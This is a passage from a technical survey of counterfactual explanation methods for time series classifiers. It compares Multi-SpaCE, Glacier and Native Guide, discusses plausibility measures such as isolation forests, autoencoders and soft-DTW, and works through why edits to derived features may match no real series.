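Someone has to find suitable values for α, β, η and λ by trial and error. Multi-SpaCE instead treats the target probability, number of points changed, number of segments and outlier score as four separate objectives. One mask dominates another if it is at least as good on all four and better on at least one. The method returns the Pareto front, which is the set of masks that no other mask in the final population dominates. For example, one mask might change very few points in five segments, while another changes more points in a single segment. Multi-SpaCE subtracts 100 from every objective of an invalid mask, so any valid mask dominates it.

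Multi-SpaCE also handles several channels. It keeps a population of 100 masks for 100 generations. During the first 75, all channels share one mask, which keeps the search small. For Cricket, with six channels of 1,197 points each, the shared mask has 1,197 entries instead of 7,182. In the last 25 generations, each channel has its own mask, and the only mutation deletes whole segments. On SelfRegulationSCP1, a set of brain recordings, a version without this final stage had an average L2 of 411, compared with 286 for the full method.

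The first masks select 20% of the time points at random. If the algorithm finds no valid counterfactual in 50 generations, it starts again with 40%, and so on up to 100%, where the counterfactual is the neighbour itself. As with ConceptCF, this ensures a valid result as long as the classifier puts the neighbour in the other class.

The mask indirectly limits how far the counterfactual can be from x, although proximity isn't one of the four objectives. The counterfactual can never be further from x than the neighbour is, by either L1 or L2, and removing a point from the mask can only bring it closer.

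### What the masks achieve

Refoyo and Luengo tested Multi-SpaCE on 15 univariate and 10 multivariate datasets, using InceptionTime classifiers with F1 scores above 0.80. The scores were 0.87 on Cricket and 0.97 on Epilepsy, so InceptionTime can learn both datasets, even though Płudowski and colleagues got very low accuracies on them.

To compare Multi-SpaCE with methods that return a single counterfactual, the Multi-SpaCE paper picks one from each front using fixed weights: 0.1 for the target probability, 0.3 for points changed, 0.4 for segments and 0.2 for the outlier score. For a series of 140 points, these weights penalize a second segment as much as about 12 additional changed points. A user who prefers a different trade-off can choose another counterfactual from the same front without a new search.

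The table shows three of the univariate datasets. Distances, points and segments are averages over valid counterfactuals only.

| Dataset (length) | Method | Validity | L2 | Points changed | Segments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HandOutlines (2,709) | Native Guide | 100% | 2.45 | 31% | 1.00 |
| | Glacier | 100% | 0.14 | 100% | 1.00 |
| | Multi-SpaCE | 100% | 0.57 | 1% | 2.48 |
| ECG200 (96) | Native Guide | 100% | 3.04 | 34% | 1.00 |
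| | Glacier | 17% | 0.42 | 100% | 1.00 |
| | Multi-SpaCE | 100% | 2.56 | 11% | 1.39 |
| FordA (500) | Native Guide | 100% | 13.66 | 43% | 1.00 |
| | Glacier | 20% | 0.59 | 100% | 1.00 |
| | Multi-SpaCE | 100% | 7.29 | 9% | 4.15 |

HandOutlines gives the fairest comparison because all three methods flipped the predicted class of every series. Glacier's counterfactuals are four times closer to the originals than Multi-SpaCE's by L2 distance, but Glacier changes every point, while Multi-SpaCE changes about one in a hundred. Native Guide always changes a single segment, but that segment covers almost a third of the series. Glacier also gets a perfect segment score of 1.00, only because changing every point leaves no gaps.

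Refoyo and Luengo ran Glacier's original code with its recommended settings and used the same type of classifier on all eight two-class datasets. Glacier's validity still ranged from 6% to 100%, so the choice of data can evidently have a large effect on it.

Multi-SpaCE also flipped the prediction for every series in the multivariate datasets, and on nine of the ten it changed fewer points than CoMTE, which replaces whole channels. But its edits weren't always readable. On Cricket it changed an average of 58 segments, compared with 3 for CoMTE. On PEMS-SF, which has 963 channels, it changed 1,230 segments and 15% of the points, while CoMTE changed 87 segments and 6% of the points.

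### Changes too small to see

*Benchmarking Counterfactual Interpretability in Deep Learning Models for Time Series Classification* (Kan, Rezaei and Liu, 2024) compared six methods on 20 univariate and 10 multivariate datasets with three types of neural network. It found that counts of changed points and segments can contradict what a person sees. In one example from GunPoint, a dataset of hand movements, the Wachter search changed every time point, so the share of points changed was 1.00 and the number of changed segments was 1, yet only two points visibly differ on a plot.

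Kan and colleagues therefore ignore any change smaller than 0.25% of the original series' range, which lowers the share counted as changed in this example to 0.01. But the threshold also splits a segment copied from a neighbour wherever the neighbour comes close to the original, so they tolerate gaps of up to 1% of the series' length. They also warn that contiguity is the wrong goal for some data, such as the Earthquakes dataset, which consists of isolated peaks.

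Ignoring small changes is safe only if they don't affect the classifier's prediction. Kan and colleagues test this by resetting every change below the threshold to its original value and classifying the series again. The Wachter search and TSEvo did poorly because the prediction often changed once these invisible changes were removed. A doctor comparing the original and counterfactual curves would attribute the different prediction to the visible change, which isn't enough to cause it. The nearest unlike neighbour and SETS, a method that swaps shapelets, did well.

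The threshold is also quite low. If a series spans three standard deviations, 0.25% of its range is 0.75% of one standard deviation. In the study by Jutte and colleagues, most of the Wachter search's changes to GunPoint, at about 4% of a standard deviation each, would still count even though they are hard to see on a plot.

The benchmark's objection applies to the later results for Multi-SpaCE, which use plain counts. Glacier's L2 of 0.14 on HandOutlines, spread over 2,709 points, is a typical change of about 0.003 per point. If the series spans three units, the threshold would be 0.0075, so most of Glacier's changes might not count, and its share of points changed could fall far below 100%. The sensitivity test would then be needed to check whether the changes above the threshold flip the prediction on their own.

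### Rankings that depend on the measure

No method in the benchmark was best on every measure. On the univariate datasets, the Wachter search scored well on L1 and L2 but tended to make abrupt changes, which L∞ penalises. Native Guide had the best L∞ score for two of the three networks. For the third, a multilayer perceptron, the unaltered nearest unlike neighbour scored best, so the largest change the other methods made at any one point tended to exceed the largest difference between the original series and that neighbour.

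The methods' rankings by L1, L2 and number of points changed were fairly stable across the three networks, but their rankings by validity, L∞ and plausibility varied. SETS did poorly by L1 and L2 on univariate data but came first on multivariate data. Kan and colleagues suspect it came first because it could make only limited changes to multivariate series and produced few valid counterfactuals.

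Refoyo and Luengo's results a year later also depend on the measure. On all eight datasets where they could run Glacier, it ranked first by L2 distance and tied for last by number of points changed.

### Whether people prefer smaller changes

These measures are meant to approximate how easily a person can understand a counterfactual. Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* by asking 167 participants to rate 85 counterfactuals for clarity, plausibility and other qualities. The counterfactuals came from tabular datasets on mushrooms, obesity and heart disease. Across all 85, neither the number of changed features nor the L1 distance correlated with the overall rating by more than 0.1 in either direction.

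On the mushroom dataset, both measures had moderate to strong negative correlations with several ratings, which Liedeker and colleagues interpret as a preference for fewer and smaller changes. On the obesity dataset, most correlations were positive, and on the heart disease dataset there was no clear pattern. The questionnaire coded 1 as the most favourable answer, so the direction of these preferences depends on whether the researchers reversed the scores before the analysis.

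With 25 to 30 counterfactuals per dataset, the study could reliably detect only strong correlations. It also used named features, such as a mushroom's odour, instead of curves. The case for contiguity depends on how a changed curve looks, which this experiment didn't test.

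## Plausibility: whether the edited series could have been recorded

A counterfactual can flip the prediction and stay close to the original but still not look like anything a sensor would record. Delaney and colleagues ran the Wachter search on five datasets and found that its counterfactuals were closer to the originals than the nearest unlike neighbours were, by both L1 and L2 distance. But many of the changes were erratic spikes, and the researchers concluded that proximity is a poor guide to plausibility.

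### Three separate demands

Papers use "plausible", "realistic" and "feasible" for at least three requirements. The edited series should resemble the training data, it should obey the physical limits of the recorded system, and, if it serves as advice, a person should be able to bring it about. A series can meet any one of these requirements and fail another.

Suppose an oven can heat by at most 5°C a minute. If an edit joins two real recordings of the oven and the temperature jumps by 20°C where they meet, almost every stretch of the edited series resembles the training data, but the oven could not have produced the whole series. Conversely, a rare heart rhythm missing from the training data looks like an outlier but is physically possible.

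Resemblance doesn't guarantee that anyone can act on a counterfactual either. If a patient's heart is permanently scarred, the edited heartbeat may look normal even though no treatment could produce it. Conversely, a patient could start walking 30,000 steps a day even if nobody in the training data did.

An edited series can be physically possible even if no action would produce it. For example, a glucose curve might dip for half an hour after lunch and then rejoin the original. Every value and rate of change may be within the body's range, but eating less at lunch would also change the rest of the afternoon. The reverse can't happen, because anything a person can bring about is physically possible.

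Physical limits are easy to check once an expert on the system has supplied them. Every value must lie between a minimum and a maximum, and |x'_{t+1} − x'_t| must not exceed the largest change possible in one time step. Most published measures only test whether the edited series resembles real ones. *Diverse Counterfactual Explanations for Anomaly Detection in Time Series* (2022) notes that plausibility is hard to evaluate without expert knowledge and uses substitutes such as smoothness. But a smoothness measure would penalize the sharp spike in every healthy heartbeat.

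### Outlier detectors

An isolation forest is a set of random decision trees trained on the original data. Each tree repeatedly picks a random time point and threshold and splits the training series by whether their value at that point is above the threshold, until each series is alone or the tree reaches a depth limit. Unusual series tend to end up alone after a few splits, so a short average path means a high outlier score. Series that score above a cut-off count as outliers, and papers report the share of counterfactuals that do.

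Each split tests only one time point, so the forest may miss a sudden jump between two ordinary values, like the one in the oven recording. The forest also ignores the classes, so a counterfactual that barely differs from a real series usually passes, even if the difference is adversarial.

Other detectors can produce very different results. Delaney and colleagues also used the local outlier factor, which compares the density of training data around a series with the density around its neighbours, and a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the training data. On Chinatown, a traffic dataset with only 20 training series, the isolation forest classed 37% of Native Guide's counterfactuals as outliers, the support vector machine 7% and the local outlier factor none. On GunPoint, the isolation forest classed fewer counterfactuals as outliers for Native Guide than for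 the Wachter search (20% against 23%), but the local outlier factor classed more (23% against 19%). Delaney and colleagues call such detectors an imperfect proxy for plausibility and recommend tests with experts.

It would help to run the same detector on real series that weren't used to fit it. If it rejects a third of those, a 37% outlier rate is little evidence that the counterfactuals are implausible.

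### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder compresses a series into a short code, then decodes the code back into a series. Its reconstruction error is the distance between the original series and the decoded one. An autoencoder trained on heartbeats should reproduce a typical heartbeat well and a strange one badly, so a low error suggests a plausible series.

The outlier score in Sub-SpaCE and Multi-SpaCE is the *increase* in this error over the original, divided by the largest error in the training set:

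max(0, error(x') − error(x)) / largest training error

The formula printed by Refoyo and Luengo has min instead of max, but their description of the term as a penalty requires max. With max, the term does not penalize the edit for oddities that were already in the original. But if typical heartbeats have an error of 1 and the original has an error of 3, a counterfactual with an error of 2.9 gets a penalty of zero even though it is about as strange as the original.

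An implausible series can also have a low reconstruction error. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) proves that a linear autoencoder can perfectly reconstruct inputs arbitrarily far from all of its training data. For example, suppose every training heartbeat has the same shape and only the height varies, between 0.8 and 1.2. The autoencoder can store the height as its code and multiply the shape by it, so it will reconstruct a heartbeat of height 50 without error.

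Bouman and Heskes found similar failures in non-linear autoencoders on tabular and image data. Some also reconstructed points in the empty space between two clusters of training data. This is particularly concerning for counterfactuals because an edit from one class towards another can easily land in such a gap.

Refoyo and Luengo's results for Coffee, a dataset of light spectra from coffee beans, may be an example. They scaled each outlier score, where lower is better, to its range in the training data, so a series that scores above 1 is more extreme than any training series.

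| Method | L2 distance | Autoencoder | Isolation forest | Local outlier factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native Guide | 1.32 | 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Glacier, editing the series directly | 0.37 | 0.98 | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| Glacier, editing an autoencoder's codes | 12.32 | 0.32 | 1.32 | 27.42 |
| Multi-SpaCE | 1.20 | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.46 |

Counterfactuals from the version of Glacier that edits codes score as by far the most plausible on the autoencoder and by far the least plausible on the other two detectors. They are also about ten times as far from the originals as those of Multi-SpaCE. An autoencoder decoded these series, so it is unsurprising that an autoencoder can reconstruct them. A method shouldn't be evaluated only with the same kind of model it uses to generate or select its counterfactuals.

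### Dynamic time warping

Dynamic time warping (DTW), which some papers use to measure proximity, can also measure how close a counterfactual is to real series of the target class. It matches the points of two series in order, so that every point has at least one match and no matches cross. The DTW distance is the smallest total over all such alignments, where each match usually adds the squared difference between its two values.

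For example, let x = (0, 2, 0, 0) and y = (0, 0, 3, 0). Both have one spike, but y's is one step later and slightly higher. Adding up the squared differences point by point gives 0 + 4 + 9 + 0 = 13. DTW instead fills in a table, where each cell adds the squared difference between its two points to the smallest of the totals above it, to its left and diagonally above to the left.

| | y₁ = 0 | y₂ = 0 | y₃ = 3 | y₄ = 0 |
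|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 0 | **0** | **0** | 9 | 9 |
| x₂ = 2 | 4 | 4 | **1** | 5 |
| x₃ = 0 | 4 | 4 | 10 | **1** |
| x₄ = 0 | 4 | 4 | 13 | **1** |

The bottom right cell holds the DTW distance, which is 1. In the alignment shown by the bold cells, x₁ matches both y₁ and y₂, the two spikes match each other, which adds 1 to the distance, and x₃ and x₄ both match y₄. Two series of length four have 63 possible alignments, but filling in the table's 16 cells is enough to find the one with the smallest distance.

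One way to score plausibility is to average the DTW distance from the counterfactual to its ten nearest series in the target class. A low average means similar shapes occur in that class, but the timing may still be wrong. If a wave in an ECG comes much too late after the main spike, DTW can stretch the flat part between them while adding almost nothing to the distance, although a cardiologist might see the delay as a sign of disease. The measure also penalises real but unusual members of a varied class.

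### The soft-DTW method

*Towards plausibility in time series counterfactual explanations*, from March 2026, builds this kind of measure into the search. Its method starts from the original x, finds the k series of the target class that are nearest to x, and adjusts x' by gradient descent to minimise this loss:

mean of (x'_t − x_t)² + mean of |x'_t − x_t| + λ · [max(0, τ − P(target | x')) + average soft-DTW from x' to the k neighbours]

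The first two terms keep x' close to x. The paper calls the second term sparsity, although it is an averaged L1 distance. The third term penalises a target probability below the threshold τ and is zero above it, so it doesn't reward extra confidence. The last term pulls x' towards the shapes of real series in the target class. The experiments use λ = 1 and k = 10.

Plain DTW is awkward to use here because its gradient comes only from the cheapest alignment. Suppose that two alignments cost 1.0 and 1.2. If a small change to x' reverses their order, the gradient suddenly switches from one alignment to the other, which can throw off the search. Cuturi and Blondel (2017), in *Soft-DTW*, replaced the minimum over all alignment costs a₁, a₂, … with a smooth approximation:

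−γ · log(e^(−a₁/γ) + e^(−a₂/γ) + …)

Every alignment now contributes to the gradient, and those with a smaller total distance contribute more. With γ = 1, the two alignments in the example have weights of 55% and 45%. The weights change smoothly as the distances change, and both are 50% when the distances are equal. We can compute the result with the same kind of table, replacing the ordinary minimum with the smooth one.

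At each gradient step, the soft-DTW term moves every point of x' towards a weighted average of the neighbours' values, giving more weight to the values that the alignments match more strongly to that point. If most neighbours have an upward wave near time point 60, the points of x' that align with it will rise.

Soft-DTW is a flawed measure of distance because comparing a series with itself need not give 0. When four zeros are compared with themselves, all 63 alignments have a total difference of 0, so with γ = 1 the result is −log 63, or about −4.1. Blondel, Mensch and Vert (2020), in *Differentiable Divergences Between Time Series*, showed that with squared differences, the series that minimises the soft-DTW to y is never y itself, and in their examples it is a smoother version of y. The counterfactual method uses soft-DTW in this form with γ = 1, so it may smooth away real detail. Blondel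 and colleagues proposed subtracting half of each series' soft-DTW to itself, and *Soft-MSM* (2026) still presents this correction as the remedy.

### What the method gains and loses

The paper compares its method with Glacier and M-CELS on eight datasets, using a small convolutional network as the classifier. The table shows results for three of the datasets. The last column is the share of counterfactuals that an isolation forest accepts as normal, so higher is better.

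| Dataset | Method | Validity | L1 | L2 | DTW to target class | Accepted as normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | Soft-DTW method | 100% | 5.98 | 0.49 | 0.06 | 100% |
| | Glacier | 46% | 9.18 | 0.80 | 1.02 | 100% |
| | M-CELS | 100% | 0.53 | 0.18 | 0.42 | 64% |
| CBF | Soft-DTW method | 100% | 9.87 | 1.07 | 0.19 | 100% |
| | Glacier | 36% | 4.06 | 0.54 | 1.42 | 99% |
| | M-CELS | 23% | 1.50 | 0.49 | 2.40 | 98% |
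| Earthquakes | Soft-DTW method | 100% | 48.99 | 2.44 | 0.78 | 92% |
| | Glacier | 0% | 8.53 | 0.66 | 1.91 | 100% |
| | M-CELS | 17% | 6.77 | 1.17 | 0.29 | 100% |

The clearest comparison is between the soft-DTW method and M-CELS on Coffee, because both changed the predicted class of every series. The soft-DTW method's total change (L1) was 11 times that of M-CELS, and its L2 distance was almost three times as large. But its counterfactuals were much closer to the target class by DTW, and the isolation forest classified all of them as inliers, compared with 64% for M-CELS.

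The results on the other datasets are harder to interpret. On Earthquakes, Glacier changed none of the classifier's predictions, yet the isolation forest classed all of Glacier's edited series as inliers. The reported distances must therefore include failed counterfactuals.

M-CELS has a better DTW score on Earthquakes than the paper's method, although the paper says its method scores best on every dataset. Glacier also has larger L1 and L2 distances on Coffee, where the paper says its own method's are larger, as on every other dataset.

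The DTW score is almost the same quantity that the method minimises, and both use ten neighbours, so a good score is unsurprising, as the paper acknowledges. The unaltered nearest unlike neighbour would have been a useful baseline. It is a real recording, so its DTW score should also be low, and the comparison would show what the optimisation adds beyond copying it.

The balance between the terms in the loss probably contributes to the large changes. As written, the loss averages the squared differences from x over all time points, while soft-DTW adds up costs along the whole alignment. If 140 voltages are each off by 0.1, the mean squared difference is 0.01, but the sum of the squared differences is 1.4. As the series gets longer, closeness to the neighbours therefore counts for more in the loss relative to closeness to x.

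Using neighbours has two further limitations. If half of them have an upward wave and half a downward one, the average pull may produce a flat line that resembles neither. The computation is also slow for long series. With Cricket's 1,197 time points, each neighbour requires a table of 1.4 million cells at every step.

*Scalable Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series via Policy Learning* uses a very different method, generating its edits with an autoencoder's decoder, but shows a similar trade-off between plausibility and distance from the original series. On 13 datasets, its counterfactuals had lower outlier scores than those of the Wachter search and Info-CELS under isolation forest and one-class support vector machine, but larger L1 and L2 distances. By local outlier factor, the methods differed little in plausibility.

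Some evidence suggests that people find this trade worthwhile. *GenFacts* (Seifi, Ibrahimi and colleagues, 2025) tested a generative method on radar recordings of gestures and on handwritten letters. The method improved plausibility by 18.7% over earlier methods and received the highest interpretability scores in a human study. However, the methods also differ in other ways, so the scores can't be attributed to plausibility alone.

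### Counterfactuals as advice

None of these measures tests whether anyone could act on a counterfactual. *Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series Should be Human-Centered and Temporally Coherent*, a position paper from December 2025, argues that current methods are inadequate for clinical recommendations. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People increasingly use counterfactuals as advice as well as explanations. A health app might turn one into a suggestion to exercise more or change one's diet.
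2. Advice has to describe something that the person can change. People can change how much they walk, but they "cannot change their ECG".
3. Actions have consequences over time. Eating fewer carbohydrates now also affects later glucose levels, so a method should change the input at one point, model the effect on the rest of the series, and only then check the prediction.
4. Current methods mostly replace points, segments or channels without modelling these effects. Researchers then score the results with distances designed for tables, in which the order of the columns doesn't matter.
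5. People follow advice imperfectly and sensors are noisy, so a recommended change should still work if the result is slightly different.

The paper's experiments mainly address the fifth premise. They apply the noise test described earlier to counterfactuals from Native Guide, CoMTE, TSEvo and AB-CF, which replaces influential segments. On ECG200, with noise at 40% of the series' standard deviation, fewer than 40% of the counterfactuals from Native Guide and TSEvo kept their predicted class. More than 65% of the corresponding original series kept theirs with three times as much noise.

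CoMTE's counterfactuals were steadier, but ECG200 has only one channel, so replacing that channel replaces the whole series with its neighbour and leaves almost no time points unchanged.

The paper reports that at a lower noise level of 20%, the classifier's confidence changed less for the originals than for the counterfactuals, but its detailed figures don't always support this. For example, for Native Guide's edits towards one of the two classes, average confidence fell by 0.13 for the originals and rose by only 0.01 for the counterfactuals.

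These tests show that many counterfactuals are fragile, probably because they lie close to the boundary between classes. The tests don't measure whether a patient could make the changes, or whether modelling later effects would lead to better advice. The case for the second, third and fourth premises is based on examples and on how the methods work. It is still strong, because a method that only copies values from another patient's recording provides no information about what would happen if this patient acted differently.

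### When a counterfactual need not be actionable

One can accept all of this and still defend counterfactuals that nobody could act on. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026), a thesis on decision-making and causality, uses the example of Mario, a homeowner whose loan application is rejected, to distinguish explanations from recommendations. If Mario asks which factors led to the rejection, he needs a contrastive explanation, which compares the input with one that would have had a different outcome. If he asks what to do to get the loan, he needs a consequential recommendation, which is a set of actions.

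A recommendation requires a causal model of how each action affects everything else, while an explanation of the classifier only requires changing its input. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (2020) points out that a recommendation also provides a contrastive explanation, but not the other way round. If flattening one wave changes the prediction from "abnormal" to "normal", a doctor learns that the prediction depends on that wave, even though no patient can flatten it at will.

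The position paper accepts this distinction and says that debugging a model and advising a patient call for different methods. The disagreement is therefore mostly about counterfactuals that people present or read as advice. Such use is hard to rule out because, as Schlegel and Seidl note, counterfactuals appeal to people partly by suggesting concrete changes.

A counterfactual meant only to describe the classifier must still resemble real data if it is to show how the classifier treats the series it will be used on. For a counterfactual meant as advice, it isn't enough to restrict edits to channels the person can influence. For example, a search allowed to edit a patient's step count but not their heart rate could double the steps and leave the heart rate unchanged. The patient could hardly produce that recording by walking more.

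## Why a change in derived features may match no series

A classifier built on derived features has the form g(φ(x)), where φ maps the series x to a feature vector z = φ(x) and g is a tabular classifier that takes z as input.

Because g takes tabular input, a standard tabular counterfactual method can explain it. The method changes z to a nearby vector z* that g assigns to another class, for example by lowering the standard deviation and leaving the other features alone. But a doctor needs to see a heartbeat rather than feature values, so the explanation also requires a series x' with φ(x') = z*.

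The preimage of z* is the set of all series that have exactly these feature values. It may be empty, in which case no series can serve as the counterfactual. It may contain many series that look quite different, and z* gives no basis for choosing between them. Or it may contain only series that no sensor would record.

### A spike with three features

Let φ compute the mean, standard deviation and maximum of a series, and consider x = (1, 1, 1, 5, 1, 1, 1, 1), which has a single spike. Its mean is 12/8 = 1.5 and its maximum is 5. The squared differences from the mean add up to 14, so the standard deviation (dividing by n = 8) is √(14/8) ≈ 1.323. Suppose g predicts class A if the standard deviation is at least 1, and class B otherwise.

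The obvious edit to the features is to lower the deviation to 0.99 and keep the mean at 1.5 and the maximum at 5. No series has these three values. The reason is Samuelson's inequality, which says that among n numbers with mean m and standard deviation σ, none can exceed m + σ√(n − 1). The proof is short:

1. Let D be the difference between the largest value and the mean. All n differences from the mean add up to zero, so the other n − 1 add up to −D.
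2. The squares of those n − 1 differences have the smallest possible sum when the differences are all equal, at −D/(n − 1) each. That sum is D²/(n − 1).
3. The squares of all n differences therefore add up to at least D² + D²/(n − 1), which equals D² · n/(n − 1). By the definition of σ, they add up to nσ².
4. So D² is at most (n − 1)σ², and D is at most σ√(n − 1).

Even with a standard deviation of exactly 1, eight values with a mean of 1.5 cannot exceed 1.5 + √7 ≈ 4.15, so none can reach 5. A mean of 1.5 and a maximum of 5 require a standard deviation of at least 3.5/√7 ≈ 1.323, which x already has. Therefore, no series of eight values with the same mean and maximum can have a lower standard deviation than x.

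Checking the features one at a time doesn't reveal the contradiction, because a mean of 1.5, a deviation of 0.99 and a maximum of 5 may each be common in the training data. The classifier g doesn't reveal it either, because it returns a label for any three numbers, whether or not a series has them. Its prediction for an impossible vector is for an input that it will never receive in use.

Editing the series itself easily flips the class. If the spike has height s and the other values stay at 1, the deviation is (s − 1)√7/8, which is below 1 for any s under about 4.02. The table compares this edit with two others that reach the same deviation.

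| Edit | Mean | Deviation | Maximum | Points changed | Features changed | L2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 1.32 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lower the spike to 4 | 1.375 | 0.99 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 1.00 |
| Move every value a quarter of the way to the mean | 1.5 | 0.99 | 4.125 | 8 | 2 | 0.94 |
| Raise the seven other values to 2 | 2.375 | 0.99 | 5 | 7 | 2 | 2.65 |
| Lower the deviation alone | 1.5 | 0.99 | 5 | No such series | 1 | – |

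An edit that changes few time points can change many features. Sparsity in features and sparsity in time points are therefore different goals, and a method that does well on one may do badly on the other. The edit that changes the fewest features may match no series.

### Many series with the same features

The mean, standard deviation and maximum don't depend on the order of the values. Moving the spike to any other position leaves all three unchanged, so eight series have the features φ(x), one for each position of the spike. No others do, because x is the equality case of Samuelson's inequality, in which all the values except the spike must be equal.

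Most preimages are much larger. Consider the feature vector with mean 1.5, deviation 0.968 and maximum 4, which g puts in class B. With the spike fixed in fourth place, seven values remain and only two equations constrain them, so there are infinitely many solutions. Two of them, with the second rounded, are:

- (1, 1, 1, 4, 1.5, 1.5, 1, 1)
- (1.29, 1.29, 1.29, 4, 0.79, 0.79, 1.29, 1.29)

The first series has a small upward wave after the spike, and the second has a downward one. The prediction depends only on the overall spread of the values, but a doctor who saw only one of the series might conclude that the classifier responds to a wave in that direction.

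L2 distance from x can't settle the choice here, because both series lie √1.5, or about 1.22, from x. Every other series with these features and the spike in fourth place is equally far away. This happens because the seven other values of x are all equal, so the mean and deviation of x' determine its distance from them. But the first series is closer in L1 distance (2.0 against 2.9) and changes fewer points (3 against 8). The direction of the wave therefore depends on the measure of closeness.

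Feature maps used in practice discard information. ROCKET keeps the highest response to each kernel but not where in the series it occurred. If a program first rescales each series to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, its features are the same for a heartbeat and for one twice as tall. When features are turned back into a series, the missing information has to come from the original series or from an assumption.

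An alternative is to show several members of the preimage. *Visualizing Object Detection Features* (2015) does this for images by searching for a set with nearly the same feature vector as a given photograph, while penalizing pairs that look too similar. A stronger penalty gives more varied images, but their features match the target less closely. Showing a doctor one heartbeat curve with a raised wave and another with a lowered wave would warn them not to give much weight to either.

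### A preimage that no sensor would record

Raising the seven low values to 2 gives the vector (2.375, 0.992, 5). This is another borderline case, so its preimage is exactly eight series, each with one spike of 5 and a value of 2 everywhere else. If the instrument always returns to 1 between pulses, none of the eight could be a real recording, even though only two features change and g puts the vector in class B.

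A penalty for implausible series can't help, because no better series matches the feature vector. The method has to discard that vector and look for another. A check on the features alone might also miss the problem, because a mean of 2.375 could be common among series with several pulses.

### Why related features make this common

The spike example is realistic because features that summarise the same values constrain one another, often in ways that are hard to spot. For example, if neighbouring values in a series have a correlation of 0.9, values two steps apart must have a correlation of at least 2 × 0.9² − 1 = 0.62, by the usual definition of autocorrelation. An edit that lowered the second correlation to 0.3 and left the first at 0.9 would match no series.

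The number of features matters too. *The Canonical Interval Forest (CIF) Classifier for Time Series Classification* (Middlehurst, Large and Bagnall, 2020) describes a forest of 500 trees. Each tree draws eight features from a pool of 25 (the catch22 features plus the mean, standard deviation and slope) and computes them on random intervals of the series. For a heartbeat of 140 values, each tree uses about 11 intervals, so the forest uses roughly 44,000 feature values, all computed from the same 140 voltages. If the features vary smoothly, the vectors that heartbeats can produce form a surface of at most 140 dimensions in a space of 44,000. Changing a few features independently will almost always give a vector off that surface, which no series matches.

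When there are fewer features than time points, a series has more freedom to match a given set of feature values, but those values can still contradict each other, as the three features of the spike show. Features that take only whole numbers can also be given impossible values. For example, a tabular method that treats the number of peaks as continuous may set it to 2.5.

Tabular counterfactual methods usually penalize the number of features changed, because short explanations are easier to read. With derived features, this penalty makes it more likely that no series has the counterfactual's feature values (an empty preimage), because changing a series tends to change several features together.

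### Searching among series

The simplest way to avoid the problem is to edit the series x' directly instead of its features. For each candidate, the search computes the features and then the prediction, g(φ(x')). Every candidate is a series, so an empty preimage can't arise. The search also measures proximity and plausibility on the series that the reader will see.

*TX-Gen* (Huang, Kitharidis and colleagues, 2024) searches in this way, and its tests include a classifier built on catch22. Its evolutionary algorithm represents each candidate by three whole numbers: the start and end of the stretch to edit, and the index of a reference series that guides the new values. The representation stays the same size however long the series is, but each candidate can edit only one stretch.

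TX-Gen also chooses its reference series by the classifier's outputs. For each series it explains, it picks references that the classifier puts in another class but with class probabilities as similar as possible to those of the explained series. Two heartbeats can therefore count as close even if their curves look different. This suits a classifier that works on derived features, because closeness between curves may be a poor guide to closeness in φ. But it requires informative probabilities, so it would not work well for pipelines that output only 0 or 1.

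The search minimises two objectives. The first is the distance in probabilities to the nearest reference, which is at most 1, or 1.01 as a penalty if the prediction hasn't changed. The second combines the share of points changed with the size of the change. Because the penalty affects only the first objective, a tiny edit that fails to flip the class can still score best on the second and remain in the final set, which therefore needs a validity check. Multi-SpaCE avoids this problem by penalising invalid candidates on every objective.

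Direct search has to compute the features of every candidate series, which is fast for 22 statistics but slow for a forest that uses tens of thousands. It also returns an edited series without identifying which feature changed the classification. Comparing φ(x) with φ(x') usually shows that many features have changed. Finding the decisive one would mean changing them one at a time in the feature table, which again produces vectors that may match no series.

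The search could instead add a penalty on the number of features that change noticeably. In the spike example, it would then find an edit that changes two features, because no series differs from the original in deviation alone.

### Matching a feature target

The other approach keeps the edited vector z* and looks for the series that comes closest to it:

minimise over x': ‖φ(x') − z*‖²

If the minimum is zero, x' is in the preimage, so its features match the edited ones exactly. Otherwise they differ, and one has to recompute the features of x' and run g on them. This round trip from edited features to a series and back shows whether the edit still produces the intended prediction.

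In the spike example, the closest match does not change the prediction. The target is (1.5, 0.99, 5), with a mean of 1.5, a deviation of 0.99 and a maximum of 5. The closest feature vector that any series can have is about (1.60, 1.25, 4.90), and one series with these features has a spike of 4.90 and seven values of 1.13. The remaining error is only 0.29, but the deviation is still above 1, so the prediction is still class A. The search spreads the error over all three features, and most of it is in the deviation, which determines the prediction here.

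Lowering the target deviation isn't enough to bring the series' deviation below 1. Even with a target of 0, and the targets for the mean and maximum kept at 1.5 and 5, the closest series has a deviation of 1.03. Getting below 1 requires giving more weight to the squared error in the deviation. Counting it 100 times as heavily gives a deviation of 1.001, still just too high, and a weight of 1,000 brings it below 1. At that weight, the mean and maximum have little influence on the search, so the original explanation ("only the deviation changes") is no longer true of the series.

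The class boundary also determines how much error is acceptable. *On the Constrained Time-Series Generation Problem* (2023) treats every point of a series as a variable and requires a computed property to match its target within a fixed tolerance, which was 0.1 in the experiments. For the spike, that tolerance around a target of 0.99 would allow a deviation of 1.09, which is in the wrong class. The target would have to be below 0.9 for every allowed result to be valid.

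When many series have the target features, the objective also needs a term for the distance from x to x'. Otherwise, the search may return a series that has those features but looks nothing like x. Starting the search from x would also favour nearby solutions, but without a distance term the result could still end up far from x. *StyleTime* (2022), which generates synthetic series by combining the content of one series with the style of another, similarly starts from the content series and adjusts its values by gradient descent.

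Direct search seems the better default for explaining a prediction, because matching can return a series whose features only approximate a valid vector. Matching makes sense when the question is about a particular feature, for example when an engineer wants to see what a vibration signal with half the variability would look like.

### The same problem in kernel methods and images

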